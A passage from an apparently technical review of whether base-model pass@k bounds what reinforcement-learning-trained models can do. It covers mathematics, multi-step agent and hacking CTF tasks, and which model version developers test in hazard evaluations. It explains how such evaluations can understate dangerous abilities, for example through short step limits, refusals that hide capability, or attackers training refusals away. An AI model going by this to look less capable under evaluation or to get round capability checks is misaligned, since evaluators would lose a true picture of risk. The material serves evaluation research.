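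On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained model, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks the models differed little, because the base model solved the problems with correct reasoning within a few tries. On Minerva, training did not improve results. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training problems, which all had whole-number answers, were too different from Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers.

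They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and q the share of responses with sound reasoning. The average reward is μ = qα + (1 − q)β. GRPO reinforces a response according to how far its reward stands above this average, in units of the standard deviation σ, so sound reasoning receives on average

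(1 − q)(α − β)/σ,

and unsound reasoning receives −q(α − β)/σ. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and q = 0.2, these come to about +1.5 and −0.4. Whenever α exceeds β, training favours sound reasoning on the problems it uses. The proof does not extend to new problems, and where a bad habit happens to produce right answers, training can reinforce the habit.

The evidence for CoT-Pass@K is narrow, since the persistent gap comes from 60 problems and one pair of models, and the judge sometimes gave contradictory verdicts. Lucky guesses also can't explain every crossing, because Yue and colleagues found crossings in coding too, where passing a full set of software tests by luck is nearly impossible.

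In hazard evaluations, the objection matters more for some tasks than others. An exploit that works is dangerous even if the model reached it through muddled reasoning. But a correct answer to a virology question is much less useful to an attacker if the model guessed it, because the attacker has no answer key to pick it out from hundreds of wrong ones.

### Token limits and sampling noise

Two pass@k curves may also cross by chance. The points on a curve all come from the same samples, so they tend to be too high or too low together, and separate error bars at each k cannot establish that the curves really cross. Yang (2026) proposes a stricter test in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. The test draws one confidence band around the whole curve of differences between the two models, and accepts a crossing only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a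 larger one.

Yang applied the test to nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, with the token limits common in earlier work. One narrowly passed, but none did after a correction for the number of comparisons. However, half of the 1,000 problems came from MATH-500, where a base model that already solves about 96% has little room to pull ahead. The result weakens the claim that crossings are universal, but it doesn't overturn the 9-point lead on Minerva, because none of the problems came from that benchmark.

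The token limit can determine the outcome, because starting models often write longer and less disciplined answers than trained ones. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of room in 30.6% of its answers, against 12.2% for its trained version, DeepScaleR, and their pass@k curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens the curves visibly crossed, but the crossing failed the test. At 32,000 it passed. An evaluator who gives both versions the same tight limit may therefore underestimate the base model in particular.

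Yang then tested four models with the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set. For the two 1.5B models, the starting model overtook the trained one somewhere between k = 11 and k = 63. For the two 7B models, the tests did not establish that the trained model fell behind at any k up to 128. All four were trained from distilled models that had already learned to write long chains of thought, rather than from base models.

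### Longer training and new abilities

One of the two 1.5B models was ProRL, which researchers at Nvidia had trained for much longer than usual and on several kinds of task. They argued in a 2025 paper that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the Nvidia researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too early and covered only one subject.

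In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's eight authors, ran a harder test on the released ProRL models. They gave the starting model and the trained one between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each problem, depending on the benchmark, and recorded whether each succeeded at least once.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model | Net loss, as a share of all problems |
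|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 3.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 1.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 0.2% |

Expansion did occur, and 39 of the 48 problems ProRL gained were outside mathematics. On three types of puzzle, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tried. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems on the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a counting task, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

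With this many attempts, lucky guesses again become a serious problem. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems in 8,192 attempts and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%, but that is a difference of three problems, and random guessing would solve nearly all 30 with that many attempts. Lucky guesses are less of a concern for the puzzle and coding results where a program checks a complete solution.

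### Problems gained and lost during training

Comparing only the start and end of training hides what happens in between. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, and tested it along the way with 256 samples per problem. On the average of Minerva and a set of olympiad problems, the scores were:

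| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs barely improved single-attempt scores and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. The researchers call this overtraining. During training, the model made eight attempts at each problem per update. A problem that it solves once in eight tries already has a pass@256 of practically 1, so more training on it cannot raise that score but can still make the model's answers less varied. By the end of training, the model solved 64% of the problems at least seven times out of eight, up from 16%.

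The study also followed the 265 problems, out of 976 across three benchmarks, that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. By epoch 2 of training, the model had solved 70 of them at least once, and at epoch 20 it still solved 38. Whether these were new abilities depends on whether 256 failures show that the base model could not solve a problem.

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives some probability to every possible token, and hence to every finite answer the sampling rules permit. Top-p sampling can reduce the chance of a particular solution to zero, but changing the settings would restore it. The practical question is how small the success rate is. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail all of the first 256 about 77% of the time, and one that succeeds once in 100 will do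 so about 8% of the time. A problem can therefore move from "unsolved" to "solved" between two tests of the same model.

Yuan and colleagues therefore calculated how easily chance could produce each change. Suppose the success rate stayed the same and the model succeeded c times in the 512 attempts before and after training. The chance that all c successes fell in the later half is

C(256, c) / C(512, c).

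The chance is 50% for one success, about 25% for two, and about 3% for five. By epoch 20 the trained model had gained 38 problems, but it solved 21 of them only once and only three of them five or more times. With 265 problems in all, chance might account for some of those three too. The evidence for losses is stronger. The trained model no longer solved 152 problems that the base model had solved, 32 of them at least five times.

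An average can also fall while a model learns to solve new problems. The base model solved 711 of the 976 problems. The trained model lost 152 of those and gained 38 others, which left 597, so pass@256 fell from 73% to 61%. It would have fallen by the same amount if the model had lost 114 problems and gained none. Together, the two versions solved 749 problems, more than either did alone.

RLVR can avoid these losses. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A milder version, which gives those problems the most weight and skips those the model often solves, improved pass@1 on all four benchmarks and matched or beat the base model at k = 256 on each. The base model did not outperform the model trained this way at any k in the experiment.

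### Why training loses some problems

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) presents a theory that focuses on problems the base model rarely solves. If 1% of attempts succeed, a group of eight contains no success 92% of the time. All eight attempts then score the same, so GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from, and the problem contributes almost nothing to that update. Updates from other problems still change the parameters, and may make the rare solution rarer before training can reinforce it.

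In Zhou's simplified model, training raises the success rate to 100% on every problem that starts above some threshold and lowers it to 0 on every problem that starts below it. Yang's measurements are less regular. Two AIME problems that the starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts were solved in 105 and 0 attempts after ProRL's training. Most hard problems became easier, often with success rates several times higher. The loss at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve, on which the trained model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. It still failed on most of these when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from. Zhou's experiments do not add a second measurement of the crossing, because the reported Omni-MATH scores for the base model and for GRPO are the same as Yue and colleagues' at k = 1 and k = 256.

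Liu's *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026) examines when such losses make the curves cross. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies used across many problems, and training as a shift of probability towards the strategies that succeed most often on average. For example, suppose strategy A solves each of nine problems half the time and never solves a tenth, while strategy B solves only the tenth, also half the time. Suppose also that the base model uses A in 80% of attempts, and the trained model in 99%.

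| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 45% |
| 5 | 87% | 87% |
| 6 | 90% | 89% |
| 20 | 99% | 91% |

The trained model is better on nine problems, but its chance on the tenth has dropped from 10% to 0.5% per attempt. The nine matter most when each model gets only a few attempts. With more attempts, both models solve the nine almost every time, so the comparison depends on the tenth. If A could also solve the tenth problem half the time, the shift would not lower the trained model's chance on it, and the curves would not cross. Liu proves that, in general, the curves must cross if training raises pass@1, each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, and only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems.

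There is also a limit on how often the curves can cross. Let G(p) be the share of problems with a success rate of at most p after training, minus the same share before it. The trained model's lead at k attempts is then

−k ∫ (1 − p)^(k−1) G(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

As k grows, the factor (1 − p)^(k−1) puts more weight on success rates near zero, so the model with fewer problems it almost never solves eventually scores higher. The curves can cross no more often than G changes sign. If training keeps problems in the same order of difficulty, the curves cross at most once, but Yang's pair of AIME problems shows that training can change the order. A base model that leads at k = 64 could therefore fall behind again at k = 1,000.

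Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand the range of problems a model can solve. This follows largely from the set-up, which lets training reweight a fixed list of strategies but not add to it. Liu did not train a language model, and whether real training creates new strategies is still in dispute. The difference between creating a strategy and reweighting one may not matter much to an attacker, since a strategy that goes from one success in a million attempts to one in ten is new for practical purposes, even if the base model already had it.

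### How large k has to be

The base model reveals more than its successor only beyond the point where the curves cross, and that point varies widely.

| Comparison | Starting model | When the starting model leads |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO for 20 epochs, on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | From somewhere between k = 4 and k = 8 |
| DeepScaleR and ProRL, on 1,060 competition problems | A distilled 1.5B model | From somewhere between k = 11 and k = 63 |
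| Four GRPO runs, on 3,000 new problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | From about k = 200, and still at 4,096 |
| GRPO for 150 steps, on Omni-MATH | Qwen2.5-7B | By 0.8 points at k = 256 |
| Two 7B models, on 1,060 competition problems | A distilled 7B model | No established lead up to k = 128 |

Yang's results, in the second, third and last rows, are the most reliable because they come from large sets of new problems. They suggest that a base model needs between ten and a few hundred attempts per problem before it solves more problems than the trained model, and that sometimes even a few hundred are not enough. At the 10 to 30 attempts that developers have used in hazard evaluations, either model could score higher. At k = 1, the trained model scored higher in every comparison in the table.

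Evaluators need a larger k to detect problems that only the base model solves, because even the base model's success rate on them is usually low. For a 90% chance of at least one success, an evaluator needs about 230 attempts if the rate is 1%, and about 2,300 if it is 0.1%. Even with that many attempts, the base model's lead across all problems is often a few points, while making hundreds of attempts can raise either model's score by more than 40 points.

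Base-model pass@k is therefore not a general upper bound on what the trained model can solve. It is a fair approximation of one for short RLVR runs on mathematics, where the trained model only occasionally solves a problem that the base model has failed hundreds of times. But changes to the training can remove the base model's lead, and distillation can raise pass@k at every k. A base model's failure is some evidence that the trained model will fail too, and that evidence weakens the more the developer adds after pretraining.

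### What small models can show about frontier models

None of these studies tested a frontier model. The largest model they tested has 32 billion parameters, and most have 7 billion or fewer. The controlled runs used a few thousand mathematics problems, whereas a frontier developer trains on many kinds of task and combines reinforcement learning with other methods. This mix matters because imitation can outperform RLVR when a model gets many attempts. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same data, either with RLVR or by imitation of worked solutions. On Minerva, RLVR scored higher with one attempt (41% to 36%), but imitation scored higher with 256 (67% to 55%). In Yang's controlled runs, a model trained by imitation stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 4,096.

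It is also unclear whether larger models would lose more or less. In the table of problems gained and lost, the net loss shrinks from 3.7% at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.2% at 14 billion. But the models were trained differently and their tests only partly overlapped, and the 9-point loss on Minerva came from a model with 32 billion parameters. Longer training on a narrow set of problems increased the losses in both experiments that tracked them. Frontier developers train for longer, but on a wider range of tasks.

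For hazard evaluations, the Minerva result raises the concern that a model trained heavily on mathematics and code could lose some of its rarer abilities in areas such as laboratory work. This could happen if the losses are greatest on tasks unlike those in training, as Wen and colleagues' explanation might suggest. None of these experiments tested this possibility, and agents that work through many steps may follow a different pattern from models that give a single answer.

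For models of any size, including frontier models, zero successes in 256 attempts are consistent with a success rate near 1%, and a trained model with a lower pass@256 than its base model may still solve problems the base model did not. The number of attempts at which the two pass@k curves cross depends on the training and the tasks, so crossing points measured on other models do not carry over to frontier models. A developer has both versions of its own model and could measure the crossing directly by running each a few hundred times on the same hazard tasks and counting the tasks that only one of them solves.

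## Base models against trained models on multi-step agent tasks

In the mathematics experiments, a model wrote one answer and a program checked it. Most tests of cyber ability and autonomy have the model act, see the result and act again, often dozens of times. Cybench, for instance, is a set of 39 hacking challenges from four competitions. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the agent gets a command line and Python inside a sealed test environment, and succeeds if it finds and submits a hidden string called a flag. Yue and colleagues found that a base model overtakes its trained version at large k, but this may not carry over to such tasks, because an early mistake changes everything the agent sees afterwards.

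### Counting steps as well as attempts

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second limit to pass@k. Pass@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may interact with its environment at most T times, where T is called the interaction depth. Evaluators estimate it by fixing T and using the same estimator as for pass@k. At T = 0 the agent has no tools, so the measure is ordinary pass@k.

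More attempts cannot always make up for fewer steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must find out who directed the film before it can search for that person. On 100 questions of this kind, a 7B model solved 3% in 64 attempts without search and 36% in one attempt with up to five searches. Tools make a similar difference in mathematics. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), a model with tools solved 68.7% of a set of Omni-MATH problems in eight attempts, while a text-only model needed 256 attempts to reach 68.4%.

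Zhai and colleagues prove that pass@(k,T) never falls as the step limit T rises, assuming an agent leaves unneeded steps unused. Their own measurements violate this assumption. On questions that compare two things, the same model's single-attempt score fell from 32% with two searches to 19% with five. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the largest step limit gives the highest score.

### Training an agent to search

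Zhai and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that need a search tool. They call the original model the base model, although it was already instruction-tuned. They then tested both versions with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. The tool searched ten paragraphs per question, two of which held the evidence. For each kind of question, the table shows how many out of 100 each version solved at least once.

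| Kind of question | Starting model | Trained model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the starting model scored slightly higher than the trained model with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%). The curves crossed near k = 4, and the trained model's lead then grew to 4 points at k = 64. This reverses the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent to solve problems it could not solve before.

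Five gains against one loss is weak evidence for that. If training were equally likely to gain or lose a question, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time (an exact paired test). Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains against two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. However, a test chosen after seeing the results deserves less weight.

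Some of the trained model's successes were also rare. It originally solved 81 of the dependent questions, but when the researchers simulated new batches of 64 attempts from the observed success rates, it solved 77 on average. Several of the original 81 must therefore have been solved in only one or two lucky runs. 150 training steps before the end, the trained model had solved 78, only one more than the starting model.

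The questions may not test dependent searches very well either. The starting model solved 67 of the 100 within 64 attempts using a single search per attempt, so most of them don't strictly need a second search.

Zhai and colleagues' explanation also fits poorly with their conclusion. On the five questions that only the trained model solved, the starting model usually found the right first paragraph but failed to use it to write a good second search. They describe training as shifting probability towards strategies the starting model already had. If so, the starting model would probably solve these questions too with enough attempts.

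Training by imitation had the opposite effect. A third version, trained to copy worked solutions to the same 200 questions, solved only 73 of the dependent questions. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitation version missed, while the imitation version solved one that the other missed. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitation version tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. But on the Minerva mathematics questions, imitation had kept more of the model's range than RLVR did. The worked solutions in this experiment followed a fixed template, which may explain the difference.

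### More environments and more attempts

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They tested agents in four environments, with up to 128 attempts per task. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid map to a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it writes programs and revises them after seeing test results. In BFCL, it calls software tools, and in InterCode-SQL, it queries databases. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which they call base models. But Qwen gives these names to versions it has already trained to follow instructions, and adds "-Base" to the names of its raw pretrained models.

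With the full number of steps, the trained agents kept a higher pass@k than the starting models as k rose to 128. The result held for three training algorithms, for two models from other families, and on Terminal-Bench, a more realistic test of command-line work. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that training a model to use tools on AIME problems raised both pass@k and the average score.

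The lead depended on the step limit. These are the 8B model's pass@8 scores before and after GRPO training, at a quarter of the step limit and at the full limit.

| Environment | Full limit | Quarter: before | Quarter: after | Full: before | Full: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 steps | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 steps | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
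| BFCL | 24 steps | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 steps | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

With a quarter of the steps, the starting model led in all four environments, but with half the steps, the trained model led in all four. The shorter limit makes some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible. However, an agent can in principle solve any of the programming and database tasks in one step, so impossible tasks don't explain why the trained model fell behind there. An evaluator who set a short limit to save money might conclude that the starting model was more capable, even though a longer limit would reverse the order.

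This weakness under short step limits comes from how the researchers trained the agents. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit during GRPO training, the 8B agent beat its starting model in every environment at every limit they tested.

### Recovering from mistakes

The trained agents did not choose better individual actions on average. Zhu and colleagues took positions from the middle of runs in two environments, had the 4B model propose 16 next actions before and after training, and scored the actions. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT positions and 42.8% of the FrozenLake positions.

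The trained model's advantage appeared after something had gone wrong. When the researchers inserted a bad move or damaged a program and let both models continue, the trained model chose the better next action in about two thirds of cases. It finished 51.3% of the FrozenLake runs, against 38.6% for the starting model, and 38.5% of the DeepCoder-MT runs, against 22.9%. These mistakes were artificial, but the trained model also recovered more often from real ones on BFCL. In 191 runs that had just hit a tool error, it corrected the error in its next action 41.4% of the time, against 27.2% for the starting model.

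In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) tested separately whether an agent reaches a good position and whether it finishes the task from there. They had one version of an agent start a simulated household task and another take over partway through. An agent trained with reinforcement learning reached positions two actions from success about six times as often as one trained by imitation. It also finished more often when both started from the same positions. The comparison includes no untrained model, but it suggests that the benefits of training can build up over a run.

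### What a log ratio of 228 means

Zhu and colleagues also asked how likely the starting model would be to produce the trained model's successful runs. For each run on Terminal-Bench, they added up

log P(response | history, trained model) − log P(response | history, starting model)

over all of the model's responses. The total reached about 228 for successful runs by the trained model, against 26 for successful runs by the starting model. These are natural logarithms, so a typical successful run by the trained model was about 10^99 times as likely under the trained model as under the starting one. Yet the starting model found the individual actions in those runs only slightly more surprising than its own. The researchers suggest that small differences at each step add up, so that the starting model could plausibly take any one of the actions but would hardly ever produce the whole sequence.

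The figure of 10^99, like the perplexities in the mathematics experiments, concerns particular runs. The starting model may also succeed in ways that the trained model never would, so it could need fewer than 10^99 attempts.

An average log ratio of 228 gives a lower bound on the starting model's success rate that is too low to be useful, and it gives no upper bound. Let p be the trained model's success rate and L the log ratio of a run. The starting model's success rate is at least p times the average of e^(−L) over the trained model's successful runs, and that average is at least e^(−average L). With an average L of 228, this guarantees only a success rate of at least p × 10^−99.

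Differences in wording alone could produce a large log ratio, because the ratio covers the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Suppose the trained model began each of 30 responses with a phrase that the starting model uses one time in 2,000, and the two models were otherwise identical. The log ratio would be 228, even though their success rates would be the same.

On BFCL, a large gap in log ratio accompanied a fairly small gap in tasks solved. When the researchers compared runs of similar length, the trained model's log ratio was about 806 higher than the starting model's, a much wider gap than on Terminal-Bench. But the starting models solved 26% and 38% of tasks within eight attempts, and the GRPO-trained models solved 30% and 45%.

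### How errors compound over a long task

A simpler reason to expect base models to struggle with long tasks is that more steps give them more chances to fail. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must go right, and each goes right with probability s regardless of what happened before. An attempt then succeeds with probability s^n. The table compares a base model that gets 70% of steps right with a trained model that gets 95% right.

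| Steps | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 10 | 2.8% | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 18% | 36% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 0.6% | 21% |

At 30 steps, the base model succeeds about once in 44,000 attempts and the trained model about once in five. 256 attempts are plenty to show what the base model can do at ten steps, but at 30 steps all 256 will almost always fail. A 90% chance of seeing one success would take about 100,000 attempts. That would cost about $1 million at the $10 per run that the UK AI Security Institute paid for its long hacking runs.

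Real agents' errors are not always independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independence a useful null model but not a confirmed law. In some studies it covers, failures cluster at a particular stage of a run. One mistake can also lead to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something like this happened in 20% of failures on one agent benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third, though deciding which steps were wrong often takes judgement.

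Difficulty also varies between steps. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors on long puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps. This can help a base model. If 28 of 30 steps are certain and the other two each have a 10% chance of success, each attempt has a 1% chance, and at least one of 256 attempts would succeed 92% of the time. But if the model is consistently wrong on even one necessary step, more attempts will hardly help. The number of hard steps and their difficulty therefore matter more than the length of the task.

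The ability to recover from errors has the largest effect on an agent's chance of finishing a task. Suppose the 70% agent notices every failed step and can retry it once. It then completes 91% of steps, and its chance of finishing all 30 rises from one in 44,000 to about one in 17, although its individual actions are no better than before. It also needs more actions to finish. This matches Zhu and colleagues' finding that trained agents recovered better from errors but lost their lead when they were allowed few actions.

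### Larger models and hacking tasks

The experiments so far used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. All three work for Surge AI, a training-data company that supplied the tasks. The model's single-attempt scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On Terminal-Bench 4, it solved none of 66 tasks before training and five afterward.

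These results do not show whether the starting model, which was already a trained coding model, would catch up if given many attempts. Zero successes in 66 single attempts are consistent with an average success rate of about 4%. If every task had that rate, the model would solve 93% of them with 64 attempts at each. If the successes all came from a few tasks, the extra attempts would add little.

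The failures on DeepSWE suggest that retrying might help, because many came close to passing. The median failed run by the starting model passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, the model built nearly everything in a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests.

The reward Mehta and colleagues used is a reason to doubt that any starting model can serve as an upper bound. According to Zhou's theory, RLVR loses the problems a model rarely solves because GRPO gets no training signal from a pass-or-fail reward when every attempt in a group fails. Mehta and colleagues instead gave partial credit for each requirement met, and no credit if the change broke something that already worked. With partial credit, training can improve a model on a task it has never completed.

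In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on hacking challenges that required breaking weak encryption. The model could use Python up to four times per attempt. On new challenges of the same types, pass@8 rose from 10% to between 88% and 90%, depending on the training method (the paper's introduction gives the starting score as 35%). Gains were smaller on picoCTF, a broader set of hacking challenges, where the best methods gained 11 points to reach 18% and one method gained a single point.

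Part of the gain came from better tool use. Before training, the model often wrote working code and then made up an answer instead of running it. Eight attempts are also too few to rule out a later crossing, since the crossings in mathematics mostly came at tens or hundreds of attempts. The result is still a serious warning for an evaluation that allows ten attempts, because testing only the starting model would have missed most of what a short round of training brought out.

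### When base-model pass@k would miss a dangerous ability

Every starting model in these comparisons had already had some training in following instructions, so none was a raw base model. A raw one would probably do worse, because agents have to follow strict formats. Muzsai and colleagues required each tool call to be a single, correctly structured block with no other text. A model that got the format right 90% of the time would manage 30 calls in a row in only 4% of attempts, however well it could hack. Evaluators could reduce such failures with worked examples in the prompt or software that repairs badly formatted calls, but the scores would then partly reflect that help.

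Base-model pass@k is most likely to miss a dangerous ability when success takes many uncertain steps and the trained model has learned to recover from errors, as in breaking into a company network and moving through it. Based on the figures in the table, a base model given 256 attempts at a 30-step intrusion would have a 99.4% chance of failing every attempt, while the trained model would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An evaluation that used the base model to rule out this ability would almost certainly reach the wrong conclusion.

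The risk is smaller where a task has only one or two hard steps, such as spotting a flaw in a short program when the rest of the exploit is routine. A few hundred attempts can then reveal a rare success, and the base model may even find a solution that the trained model no longer can. The base model's failed runs are a better guide to which case applies than the task's length in steps. If the failures are scattered across many stages, even hundreds of them are poor evidence about the trained model. If nearly all runs stop at the same obstacle, the attempts have at least tested that obstacle hundreds of times.

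## Choosing which version of the model to test

Besides the base model and the model it releases, a developer can test a helpful-only model or a version fine-tuned (trained further) on the hazardous task. The table shows who could run each version and how its score might mislead. An API user sends requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. A downloader has a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

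| Version | Who could run it | Why its score may understate the risk | Why its score may overstate the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A downloader if the developer publishes it, a thief, an insider, or the developer as a start for later training | It follows instructions and uses tools badly, and lacks whatever later training adds | Over hundreds of attempts, some answers are right by luck |
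| Helpful-only model | An insider, a thief, or a downloader who trains away the refusals | It may come from an earlier, weaker snapshot, and may still refuse sometimes | API users face refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Released model | An API user, a downloader or a thief | Refusals can hide an ability that an attacker could recover | Evaluators may have better tools and more attempts than most users |
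| Model fine-tuned on the hazardous task | A downloader, thief or insider with enough data, skill and computing power, or an API user if the company sells fine-tuning | An attacker may have better data or training methods than the evaluators | Few attackers can train a model as well as its developer can |

### Reasons to test the base model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further and run it without the developer's filters. OpenAI points out that it cannot add safeguards or revoke access after an open release. A developer that publishes its base model therefore has to test it like any other release.

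The risk of theft is a weaker reason to test the base model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites experts who believe that determined states could steal frontier models' weights. But a thief who can steal the base model can probably steal the finished one too, so the base model adds risk only if it can do or learn something that the finished model cannot.

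Some evidence suggests that a base model can learn more from reinforcement learning than a fine-tuned one. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning at various stages of pretraining. This raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on primary-school mathematics problems. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The fine-tuning also lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning alone left them about the same.

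An attacker who starts from the base model might therefore end up with a more versatile model than one who starts from the instruction-tuned version. However, the experiment used a very small model, and on harder problems, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model compared less well with fine-tuning.

Base models also give more varied answers, which can help when only one of many attempts has to succeed. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four versions that had further training. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model spread its answers fairly evenly, while Meta's instruction-tuned version chose 7 most of the time.

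More varied answers are not necessarily more often correct. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models recall facts before and after reinforcement learning. The models did substantially better after reinforcement learning at up to 64 attempts, and the gap narrowed as k approached 256. That result gives no reason to prefer the version from before reinforcement learning for questions about hazardous knowledge.

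### Predicting what training will achieve

If a base model's rare successes predict which abilities further training will make reliable, testing it could also give the developer time to prepare safeguards before the more dangerous version exists.

This kind of prediction works well for average scores. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, on many selections of worked solutions and then gave each version reinforcement learning. They compared how well different scores before reinforcement learning predicted the versions' final ranking by average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.92 to 0.98 for pass@64 and 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1.

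Those starting versions were all instruction-tuned, but Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern in true base models. Snapshots with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. But training sometimes failed on the earliest snapshots, and they left those runs out of their main results.

Hazard evaluations usually concern particular abilities, which are much harder to predict. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied 18 training runs, mostly reinforcement learning by other research groups, on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. One was a distilled model and the other was a base model pretrained for mathematics. Duan looked at competition problems that the starting model solved at least once, but in no more than about 10% of attempts.

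A problem's success rate before training correlated only weakly with its average gain, with a rank correlation of 0.19 for the distilled model and 0.29 for the base model. Separate runs agreed closely on which problems improved, so the gains were not random, and a perfect predictor could have reached a rank correlation above 0.9. The earlier success rate therefore explained only about 4% of the predictable variation for the distilled model and 10% for the base model.

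Duan found that the gains of one trained version of a starting model predicted those of another better than a combination of all the signals available before training did. The correlation between the two versions' gains was 0.52 for the distilled model and 0.34 for the base model, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the combined signals. A developer that has already trained one model from a given base may therefore learn more about the next by testing the first than by sampling the base.

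*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) examined what happens when a model never succeeds before reinforcement learning. Small models were given a toy task that required applying two operations in sequence to a five-digit string. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu prepared 18 versions of three models, with different amounts of practice on the operations separately and in combination. Each version made 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems, before and after the same reinforcement learning. The table shows five versions.

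| Model | Practice before reinforcement learning | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-1B | One operation, then 300 combinations | 0.1% | 2% | 23% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Both operations, then 100 combinations | 6% | 18% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Both operations, then 300 combinations | 19% | 53% | 87% |

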